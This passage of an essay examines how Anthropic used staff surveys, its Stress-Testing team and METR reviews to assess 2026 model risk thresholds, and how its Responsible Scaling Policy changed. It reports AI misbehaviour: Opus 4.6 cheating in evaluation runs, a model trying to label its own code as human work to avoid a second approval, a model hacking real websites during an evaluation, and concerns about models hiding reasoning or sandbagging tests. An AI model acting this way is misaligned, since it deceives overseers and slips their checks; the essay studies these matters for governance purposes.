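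Google's second market is a documented example of forecasting inside a company that develops AI. Staff predicted when Google would build large language models into Gmail, and how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the next version of its LaMDA model would have. Executives would rather have known the same things about Microsoft's Outlook and OpenAI's next GPT model, according to a passage from Schwarz's 2024 essay that a Hacker News commenter quoted. Schwarz thinks questions about competitors avoid almost all the trouble that internal ones cause, because they don't contradict a manager's plan.

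Staff forecasts about competitors could still give an AI lab reason to doubt its official view. The case for staying at the frontier depends partly on what rivals would do if the lab fell back. A lab could ask its staff whether a particular rival will release a model above a stated level of ability by the end of the year, or publish safety tests before its next launch. If staff consistently overestimated their rivals' speed or recklessness, the lab would have evidence against one of its reasons for hurrying.

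## Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model had crossed a risk threshold

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff on whether the model could soon do the job of an entry-level researcher. It relied mainly on their answers in deciding that the model had not crossed a capability threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk from its models. The RSP requires more safeguards or more analysis when a model reaches such a threshold.

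Outsiders know a lot about this poll because Anthropic described it publicly and then showed the questions to METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At first, five of the 16 people polled gave answers that did not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. After contacting them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it had done so.

### Why the finding depended on staff judgment

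Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, defines the threshold, called AI R&D-4, as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic worries that models able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

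Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this out. They were short research tasks, and a model that failed them clearly could not do a researcher's whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one, it achieved a 427-fold speedup of low-level computer code, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of work by a human expert. It used experimental scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. It did less than half as well with the standard scaffolding, so better scaffolding might bring out abilities that the other tests had missed.

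Passing these tests does not show that a model can do the job, since a researcher also has to manage vague projects over several weeks and decide what matters to the organization. The tests could therefore no longer distinguish a model that had crossed the threshold from one that had not. Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the testing software and analyze results under time pressure, and acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could exploit this. Asking people about their own experience at least provided evidence that did not come from that software.

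Anthropic wrote that its case for ruling out that the model had crossed the threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that the company had gone ahead on the basis of an employee survey. Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under its existing safeguards, but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down and that every other lab's system was worse.

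A different answer would have required little more of Anthropic. Under its policy, a model that crosses AI R&D-4 must meet a security standard, which Opus 4.6 already met, and the company must argue in writing that it has reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. Because Anthropic was unsure about the threshold, it decided to write a report on sabotage risks anyway, and published it on 10 February, shortly after the launch. It compared this caution to its handling of a weapons-related threshold for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if its employees' answers were an obstacle to a release.

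### The question and the first answers

For earlier models, Anthropic had surveyed only its heaviest users of Claude. This time it included people from general research channels and people who maintain infrastructure. It explained that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, which would make the model look more capable than it is across the company. But Anthropic also acknowledged that people who have used a model only a little are poorly placed to judge it.

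The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher (L4 at Anthropic) within three months. Anthropic asked participants to assume modest improvements in scaffolding and tools, and to answer for their own area of work. The table combines Anthropic's count of the first answers with METR's account of the results after the follow-up.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
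|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (less than a 50 percent chance) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer after being contacted | – | 1 |

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold. It wrote that it would "broadly expect" many, across most or all areas of its research, if a model had crossed it. Five out of 16 may or may not count as many.

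Participants also estimated that the model had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or twice as much work done. Several thought the model had enough "raw power" for an L4's work and said that, with some help, it sometimes finished a week's worth in less than a day. They also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases.

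### The follow-up

Some of the five positive answers seemed inconsistent with the same people's other answers. For example, some participants thought the model could replace an L4 but was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help, and others reported very little benefit from using it. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views, and concluded that they had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or become more pessimistic on reflection.

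Checking strange answers is more sensible than taking every misreading at face value. There is also a reason to check positive answers first. Someone who imagined a threshold easier to cross than the real one and still answered "unlikely" would presumably give the same answer about the real one, so this mistake matters only among people who said yes.

But participants may also have made the opposite mistake, answering "unlikely" because they thought of a senior colleague or assumed that the replacement had to work with no new software. Anthropic does not report asking any of the other 11 what they had in mind. It also does not report how the person who claimed a 700 percent productivity gain answered the replacement question. If that person said "unlikely", the combination of answers would have been a reason to message them too.

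The final result also depended heavily on how much new scaffolding respondents were asked to imagine. Anthropic wrote in the same system card that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 could already do an entry-level researcher's work "given sufficiently powerful scaffolding and tooling". This fits the count of zero only because the question specified modest improvements.

### METR's objections

Anthropic used the survey again in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment of that argument. METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, and rated none critical.

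METR rated the answer options a significant problem. The lowest chance on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, each would have ticked "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that none of its staff believed the model would meet the threshold. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1 percent, or letting people write in any percentage. Traders in Google's and Ford's markets could express the difference between 40 percent and 1 percent through the price.

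METR also doubted that employees could answer such questions accurately. Its randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it skeptical of people's judgments about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially skeptical when people who had spent little time with a model had to estimate the most it could do. By looking beyond heavy users, Anthropic may have made its sample more representative but also less well informed.

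METR thought the wording of the survey could also have influenced people, though it rated this problem minor. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level associated with the threshold, and introduced it as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". METR didn't object to telling people what the survey was for, but thought it might make them somewhat more likely to rule the level out. The main question appeared in a table whose heading described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect to see them had to contradict the heading.

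METR considered the follow-up another minor problem. Employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and Anthropic had chosen to talk to the people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no reason to think these conversations had put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only Anthropic's summaries of them.

Asch's experiments make the worry plausible. His subjects made fewer errors when they wrote their answers down, and far fewer when they had a single ally. The five employees answered on a form, but then each had to explain that answer to a colleague. If nobody told them that four others had also answered yes, each may have thought they were the only one to do so.

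The most concrete error was Anthropic's statement that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five participants had never directly said the model didn't meet the threshold, but "was clearly answering something different". In the original version of its review, METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue because Anthropic had treated a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped the objection from the updated version.

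### From the survey to the risk of catastrophe

METR also objected to the rest of the argument. Anthropic reasoned that a model that can't replace entry-level AI researchers can't fully automate AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for the time being. METR replied that AI could speed up research dramatically long before automating all of it. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people chose the direction, progress might be much faster even if no one had lost their job to a model.

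Anthropic also treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it assumed models would automate AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for example by comparing how well models perform against experts in different fields.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests of the model and because people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely only on what Anthropic presented. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer, but in February it did not yet have months of public use to support it.

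### How much 16 answers can show

METR considered the small sample a minor problem. How much it matters depends on what one wants to rule out.

Suppose a share p of all the technical staff would answer yes, and Anthropic picks 16 of them at random. The chance that none of the 16 says yes is

(1 − p)<sup>16</sup>.

If about 17 percent of employees believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, the survey would have a 5 percent chance of finding none who did. A count of zero is therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with as many as one employee in six holding that belief. The limit is higher if the count is above zero.

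| How one counts the survey | Positive answers | Largest share of staff who might agree |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic published it | 0 of 16 | 17 percent |
| Leaving out the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 18 percent |
| Letting that person's first answer stand | 1 of 16 | 26 percent |
| Using everyone's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55 percent |

Changing one person's answer from "no" to "yes" raises the limit by nine percentage points, so METR's objection to the count mattered.

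The published result still does reasonably well on Anthropic's own test. If the model had crossed the threshold and half the staff would have said so, the chance that none of 16 respondents would say so is about 1 in 65,000. If the final answers were honest and well informed, the survey is strong evidence that belief in a drop-in replacement was not widespread. It cannot show that the belief was rare, and even if only a few people held it, they might be the ones who know most about a particular kind of work.

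The calculation assumes random selection, but Anthropic deliberately chose people in a mix of roles, so the result could be too high or too low depending on whom the survey reached. Anthropic could have run a larger survey, since it has surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude. If none of 132 randomly chosen people had said yes, the limit would have been about 2 percent.

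### What happens when only one side is corrected

Selective follow-up can distort a count even if nobody feels pressured. Suppose 4 of the 16 really believe the model could replace an L4, and 15 percent of people misread the question and choose the wrong answer. On average, the first answers will look like this:

| What people really think | Tick "yes" | Tick "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could replace an L4 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4 |
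| It could not | 1.8 | 10.2 | 12 |
| Total | 5.2 | 10.8 | 16 |

The company sees about five positive answers, as Anthropic did. It asks only those people neutral follow-up questions, and everyone who misread the original question corrects their answer. This removes the 1.8 mistaken yeses and leaves 3.4. But the company never contacts the 0.6 people who meant yes and ticked no, so the published count is lower than the true figure of 4. Contacting all 16 people would have produced the right number.

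This bias is fairly small and cannot explain a fall from five to zero. If four people had really held the view, the chance that all four ticked the wrong box would be about 1 in 2,000. With neutral questions, the yes answers could all have disappeared only if nearly all of them were mistakes or if people changed their minds when asked about them. Anthropic's account includes some mistakes and some changes of mind.

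If all five were mistakes, it was a poor question. Only about 8 percent of surveys would get five or more positive answers if 15 percent of people misread the question and nobody truly held the view. Five out of 16 suggests that closer to a third of participants misunderstood, in which case it would be surprising if none of the other 11 had. If people changed their minds instead, they may have thought harder about the question or deferred to whoever was asking. A summary of the conversation would not necessarily show which.

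Anthropic could have avoided most of this by sending a clarified question to all 16 and letting them answer again in private, so that no one had to defend a minority view to a colleague. Publishing both rounds would then have shown outsiders how many people changed their answers in each direction.

### The next survey

Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 people for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model it described in an April 2026 system card. According to Anthropic, one participant thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50 percent chance of having one after three months of work on scaffolding.

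In total, five of 18 people, or 28 percent, gave the model at least even odds, compared with 31 percent in the first answers about Opus 4.6. The published counts differ much more, at five for this model and zero for Opus 4.6, mainly because Anthropic did not follow up with respondents this time. It wrote that it suspected the numbers "would go down with a clarifying dialogue", as they had before.

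Printing the answers as people gave them was an improvement. The prediction that the number of positive answers would fall is harder to defend, because it assumes that the earlier conversations had removed only mistakes. A dialogue with all 18 people might also have changed some negative answers to positive.

| Feature | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | 16 | 18 |
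| Follow-up | Only the five whose answers implied more risk | None |
| Published result | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18 "already", 4 at even odds within three months |
| Lowest answer available | Less than 50 percent | Not published |
| Wording of the questions | METR found it leading | Not published |
| Did the question match the threshold? | Yes | No, because the threshold had changed |

METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March, so the company may have known of them before it published the second survey. But it may have skipped the follow-up for other reasons, such as lack of time. The sample was only slightly larger, and still too small to show whether opinion had shifted between the two models.

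Anthropic concluded that the answers were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an L4. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this was the wrong test, because ruling something out requires evidence that is inconsistent with it. These answers were also consistent with the model being such a replacement. If a model that had crossed the threshold would persuade about 30 percent of the staff, one would expect about five positive answers out of 18, which is what Anthropic got. Anthropic could have answered the objection only if it had said beforehand how many positive answers would change its mind.

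By then the answer mattered less, because a new version of the RSP had changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Even if all 18 people had said that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level colleague, that would not have shown that the model met either condition. Anthropic argued that doubling each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress, because additional research effort brings diminishing returns.

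Anthropic based its April finding mainly on its everyday experience of using the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for applying the policy, talked to employees, watched their work, and judged that the model was not close to replacing those employees. Anthropic called this an informed decision but admitted that its reasons were hard to convey to others. The officer may have spoken to far more people than the survey reached, but outsiders don't know how many of them took a different view, as five of 18 employees did on the survey.

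### System cards without a staff survey

Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was no advance on Mythos Preview, so it could rely on its earlier finding. In June it needed a new finding for its next frontier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of that model, includes no staff survey in its discussion of automated research. The company again put most weight on everyday use, and added that the model's abilities fit the existing trend. Its internal measures showed that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully, but far too little to double its overall pace of progress. Those measures include productivity estimates, but Anthropic keeps most of them secret for competitive reasons.

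Instead of employees' opinions, Anthropic published examples of the model's mistakes, drawn from 886 ordinary uses inside the company. In 41 of those uses, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In another case, it tried to label its own code as a person's work so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. Such examples give outsiders something specific to assess. But Anthropic chose them to illustrate the model's shortcomings, and it did not count how often an entry-level employee makes comparable mistakes.

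Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, also had no staff survey in its section on automated research. This time the company described the model's weaknesses without quoting examples. It reported a new test called CoBench, in which a model gets the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past moment and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85 percent, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a model that could replace its researchers.

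A test with known answers is probably a better way to judge what a model can do than asking 16 people to guess. It doesn't depend on how well employees understand their own productivity, and nobody can lower the score by sending a private message. But Anthropic's staff chose the problems and the 85 percent mark, and the test covers only one part of a researcher's job. Anthropic also wrote in September that it was less confident in its finding than before, partly because of early signs of possible acceleration. An anonymous survey might have shown whether the people doing the research were more worried about those signs than the people writing the report.

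Anthropic could have used METR's criticisms to improve the survey, but instead it stopped presenting one as part of its case in these two system cards. That removed some of the faults, including the leading questions and the selective follow-up, but it also removed a published number that could contradict the company's finding.

### Anonymity and the question of catastrophe

Anthropic did not describe the Opus 4.6 survey as anonymous, and the follow-up shows it was not fully so. Someone at the company could identify who gave the five answers and message them. Participants might have expected this in a group of 16 whose answers would help decide how the company classified its most important new product.

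Full anonymity would have prevented Anthropic from asking about the contradictory answers. A company can keep participants anonymous and still follow up if an outside organization holds the list of names and passes questions between them. In a small survey, the company would also have to leave out details such as a participant's team, since colleagues could easily guess which infrastructure engineer thought the model was ready to replace a researcher.

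Anonymity would matter even more if a lab asked its staff directly about danger. In the surveys for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked about ability. An employee could think a model was unable to replace a junior researcher but too dangerous to release, or able to replace one but safe to release, and the replacement question would not reveal their view of the danger. It is unclear whether any lab polls its staff on the chance of catastrophe, and a lab could do so without publishing the results.

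Some employees, such as Hubinger, give their own estimates of the probability of disaster, but people who speak publicly under their own names are not a random sample. Fear of AI is part of Anthropic's own view, so a poll on that probability alone might show a lot of worry and very little dissent. To find dissent, a lab would also have to ask employees whether its work raises or lowers the probability, and whether it should release the next model.

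## Anthropic's internal reviews of its own risk reports

Besides surveying employees, Anthropic asks its Alignment Stress-Testing team to write critiques of the reasoning in its risk reports, in which the company argues how much risk its models pose. Unlike Israel's devil's advocate office, this red team can agree with what it reads, which should make its objections harder to dismiss.

### The pilot report

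In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May. Sabotage here means harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would require this kind of argument about a model's risk once the model crossed a certain capability threshold, and Anthropic had never written a complete one.

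Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the Stress-Testing team's review. Anthropic published it with the report, along with an outside review by METR. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said that the internal team had all the same information as the authors, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results.

The Stress-Testing team could also read the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version to prevent misuse or protect commercial secrets. According to Anthropic (2025), the company's technical staff more broadly could read them too, so a researcher outside the team could check the full argument. Anthropic asked the team and METR to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

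Bowman called the team independent but did not say whom it reports to. By September 2026, Hubinger was leading Anthropic's alignment science work. Managers would find it hard to ignore a reviewer of that rank, but a senior reviewer may also be responsible for some of the work under review.

The exercise took about six months. Bowman said that most of the recent work had been gathering information by talking to hundreds of people. The authors needed to know, for example, who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. They found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, affected two or three of the ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe.

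### Where the reviewers agreed and disagreed

Anthropic based its argument on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning when doing complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then examined nine routes to catastrophe and concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

Both sets of reviewers accepted that conclusion. Bowman said the Stress-Testing team disagreed with some of the report's framings. The announcement acknowledges that both reviews cast doubt on parts of the argument and evidence.

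METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes three significant disagreements, the most important of which is about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had evidence that Opus 4 could not conceal a complicated plan, but METR pointed out that leaving a motive unwritten might not be complicated. A model could learn during training not to write such thoughts down, without working out a strategy for hiding them.

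This weakened another part of the argument, in which Anthropic relied on behavioral tests to show that the model had no dangerous goals. If recognizing a test is also simple, a model could behave well during tests without leaving any sign that it had recognized them. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out.

METR's remaining significant objection was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models. That difficulty would depend on the company's precautions, and without any, even a fairly weak model might succeed.

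Anthropic and METR also differed over what a scheming model would want. Anthropic argued that such a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then give it less to do. METR replied that a patient model might want to avoid attention until it had a better opportunity. Neither side could settle this by running another test on Opus 4.

METR still thought significant sabotage unlikely, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. But "very low" does not specify a probability, and Anthropic wrote that it could not reach a consensus on a precise one. One reader might take the phrase to mean a 1 in 10,000 chance and another a 1 in 200 chance, so the authors and reviewers may have agreed less than they appeared to.

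### Publishing before everyone agreed

Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse every concern in the two reviews. They believed more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published rather than "delaying to await consensus" on difficult questions.

Anthropic handled dissent well by publishing its forecast and the reviewers' objections together, whereas Israel's ministers heard only the confident forecast before the 1973 war. If publication had required the reviewers' consent, both sides would have had a reason to bargain over the wording until readers could hardly see the disagreement.

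It was also easy to do, because nobody had to decide whether an unresolved objection should delay a release. Customers had been using Opus 4 for five months, and Anthropic had already decided that the model did not cross the threshold, so its policy did not depend on the report.

### What METR's questions uncovered

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a draft. Soon afterwards it also received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. METR then gave Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

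One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Anthropic monitors this text for bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may just stop writing them down. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

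Anthropic revised the report and also wrote in it that it had moved away from such training with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Bowman and colleagues write that drafting the report and working with both review teams supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models. This is the strongest evidence that the reviews affected a decision. The episode also shows the value of having an outsider ask for a written answer to a basic question, since people inside a company may assume that a colleague has already checked.

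METR had limited means of checking what Anthropic told it. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to find out whether those answers were misleading. Anthropic asked for volunteers and allowed METR to contact them privately, but METR interviewed only one person before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

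### Harsher reviews in 2026

Anthropic sent METR its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, after releasing the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raises two major objections. METR thought Anthropic had too little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities, partly because Anthropic relied on the 16-person survey. METR also thought the tests of the model's behavior might be missing things.

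METR had its own evidence for the second concern. While measuring the models' abilities, it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the tests.

As it did for automated research, METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

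| | Pilot report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | February Risk Report, section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR began its review | 20 August 2025 | 11 February 2026 | 6 March 2026 |
| Significant problems in an earlier version of the review | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Significant problems after Anthropic's revisions, made or expected | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes, partly because of weeks of public use | Yes, but not on the evidence presented |
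| Anthropic's internal review | Published | METR saw a draft | METR received it as nonpublic material |
| Anthropic's control over METR's text | Checked it for confidential information and changed nothing | Could veto publication; METR reworded one minor point | Could veto publication; no redactions |

The falling counts show that Anthropic responded to criticism, but a reader who saw only the final review would not know how many problems the original report had. METR published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and METR (2026) recommends reading the review of the version it first received.

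Some objections disappeared because Anthropic gave METR more information privately. In one exchange, Anthropic admitted flaws in an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried that the report's other experiments had undiscovered flaws.

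Anthropic could have vetoed METR's 2026 reviews but did not. Blocking one would have been awkward, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that the reviews were under way. A reviewer that knows it can be vetoed may still soften its criticism, and METR hopes that in future Anthropic will only be able to redact its reviews. But METR was willing to write that the February Risk Report failed to support its own conclusion.

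The Stress-Testing team continued its work after the pilot. For the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again gave the team and technical staff access to the redacted text, but it is unclear whether the company has published any of the team's reviews since the pilot. METR's reviews can't substitute for the team's, because they don't show where Anthropic's own employees disagreed with the company's argument.

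### Claude as a reviewer, and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains a review by Claude, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Both Claude and Mowshowitz were concerned that a company that knows how it will test its models may end up training them to do well on the tests. Claude has no shares or promotion to protect, but Anthropic trained it, and the report was about Claude models. Its review can add to a human review but is a poor replacement for one.

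The report also covers two models that Anthropic did not plan to release widely. Anthropic had begun formally reviewing new models before using them internally, a change Mowshowitz welcomed. This review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. It happens early enough to stop a model from being used, but the reviewers have to rely largely on tests of earlier versions.

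In its review of the pilot, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents, so that its claims to have found none would be more convincing. This turned out to be good advice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

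The lack of major incidents involving Opus 4.6 had reassured METR. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes plans for METR to independently review two of those incidents.

### What the Responsible Scaling Policy requires

Anthropic has revised the RSP often. The table draws on the company's list of updates, Anthropic (2026), and on the policy itself.

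| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Split the threshold for AI research into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards covers |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduced regular risk reports and public safety goals; ended the commitment to keep risk acceptable whatever rivals do |
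| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Kept the position that Anthropic cannot commit alone to its industry-wide recommendations |

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also share the full Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals, with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. An employee who thinks the company has quietly abandoned a goal can therefore compare the roadmap with what happened.

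Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect most of the board, can also request an external review of a risk report. Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly and get its approval for the choice of reviewers. The approval requirement removes one obvious weakness of outside review, that a company can choose a reviewer it expects to be lenient.

Until its models reach the policy's highest threshold for automating research, Anthropic aims to have its risk reports reviewed externally but is not required to. After that, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires at least one reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". The Trust's power is an important safeguard in the meantime, but the Trust had not used it for the August report. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least use it next time. The Next Web's *Anthropic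 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* listed an external review first among the things that would settle questions about the report.

### Removing the unilateral commitment

METR sent Anthropic its draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February 2026. The day before, Anthropic had adopted version 3.0 of its RSP, which removed the previous version's promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Keeping that promise could have meant pausing development if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready.

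Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents this as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

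Anthropic replaced the promise with plans it will carry out regardless of what rivals do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It has committed to following those recommendations only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that no longer believes it would keep a promise should say so before the time comes to keep it, since other people may be relying on it. A pause by one company might also achieve little. But being free to pause is very different from having promised to, because a company needs a promise most when it has become hard to keep.

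Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the RSP's thresholds. The original idea was that the company would agree in advance to take a certain step if a model reached a certain level. Mowshowitz now expects labs to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and wants them to make some real sacrifice before loosening a rule. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what seem like good decisions about which models to release.

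The change to the weapons threshold shows why critics worry. According to The Next Web, the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic reported in August that its models might significantly help such people but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic benefited from the change.

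It is unclear how many employees opposed removing the unilateral commitment, or whether the Stress-Testing team reviewed the argument for doing so. Anthropic's list of updates records what changed in each version but not whether any staff objected.

### Reviewing the race itself

The reviews and the decision to drop the commitment concern different quantities. Let r be the risk that Anthropic's models would add over the next year if it continued, and d the amount by which the risk from everyone else would rise if it paused. The effect of a pause on the total risk is roughly

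d − r.

A pause makes the world safer if r is larger than d. Suppose r is 1 percentage point.

| What rivals do if Anthropic pauses | d | Effect of the pause on total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 0 | Falls by 1 point |
| They become less careful, because Anthropic has lost its influence on them | +2 | Rises by 1 point |
| They take longer over testing, because they have one rival fewer | −0.5 | Falls by 1.5 points |

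The Stress-Testing team and METR help to estimate r. Anthropic's argument for dropping the commitment depends on d, but Anthropic gives no estimate of d in its explanation of the change. It may not even be clear whether d is positive.

If r is as low as the reviewers believe, a pause now would achieve little, and even a small d would outweigh it. But the old commitment was meant for a future where r was unacceptably high. To justify continuing in that case, Anthropic would have to show that d was even higher, which is a much stronger claim than saying its current models are safe.

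The house view also affected the pilot report. One of its nine routes to catastrophe was a model leaking its developer's secrets. Such a leak makes a catastrophe more likely only if the world is less safe when that developer is weaker, or when whoever gets the secrets is stronger. METR agreed that this route added little risk and did not question that assumption. The Opus 4.6 report lists eight routes and omits leaks.

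A review of Anthropic's strategy would need different evidence from a review of a model. The reviewers could check whether rivals sped up after Anthropic's past launches, or slowed down when it held a model back. They could ask which of its safety methods other companies have adopted, and whether developing those methods required a frontier model. They could also compare how careful different labs are. METR used a similar list of assumptions with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, and that list could be a starting point.

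It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has ever asked a team to argue against its strategy. When Anthropic published its pilot, Bowman and colleagues knew of no other frontier developer that had produced even a full argument about the risk of its models pursuing their own goals. A review of whether to compete at all would be harder to commission, because the reviewers might conclude that their employer should give up its main business.

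Anthropic's policy allows for an outside review of the company's case for staying at the frontier. Under version 3.0 of the policy, risk reports should reflect the company's reasoning about whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks. Anthropic included a "risk-benefit determination" in the February report, and the August report has a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company. METR's review of the February report covered only automated research. The Trust could ask an outside reviewer to examine that case as well, and it would have to approve whoever Anthropic chose.

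## Formal dissent channels at the US State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Anthropic's Stress-Testing team reviews the risk reports the company gives it, whereas employees who use a dissent channel choose what to dispute. The US government has two long-running examples. American diplomats have been able to send formal objections to the secretary of state since the early 1970s. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, can dispute a judgment both before and after the agency adopts it.

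### The origin of the Dissent Channel

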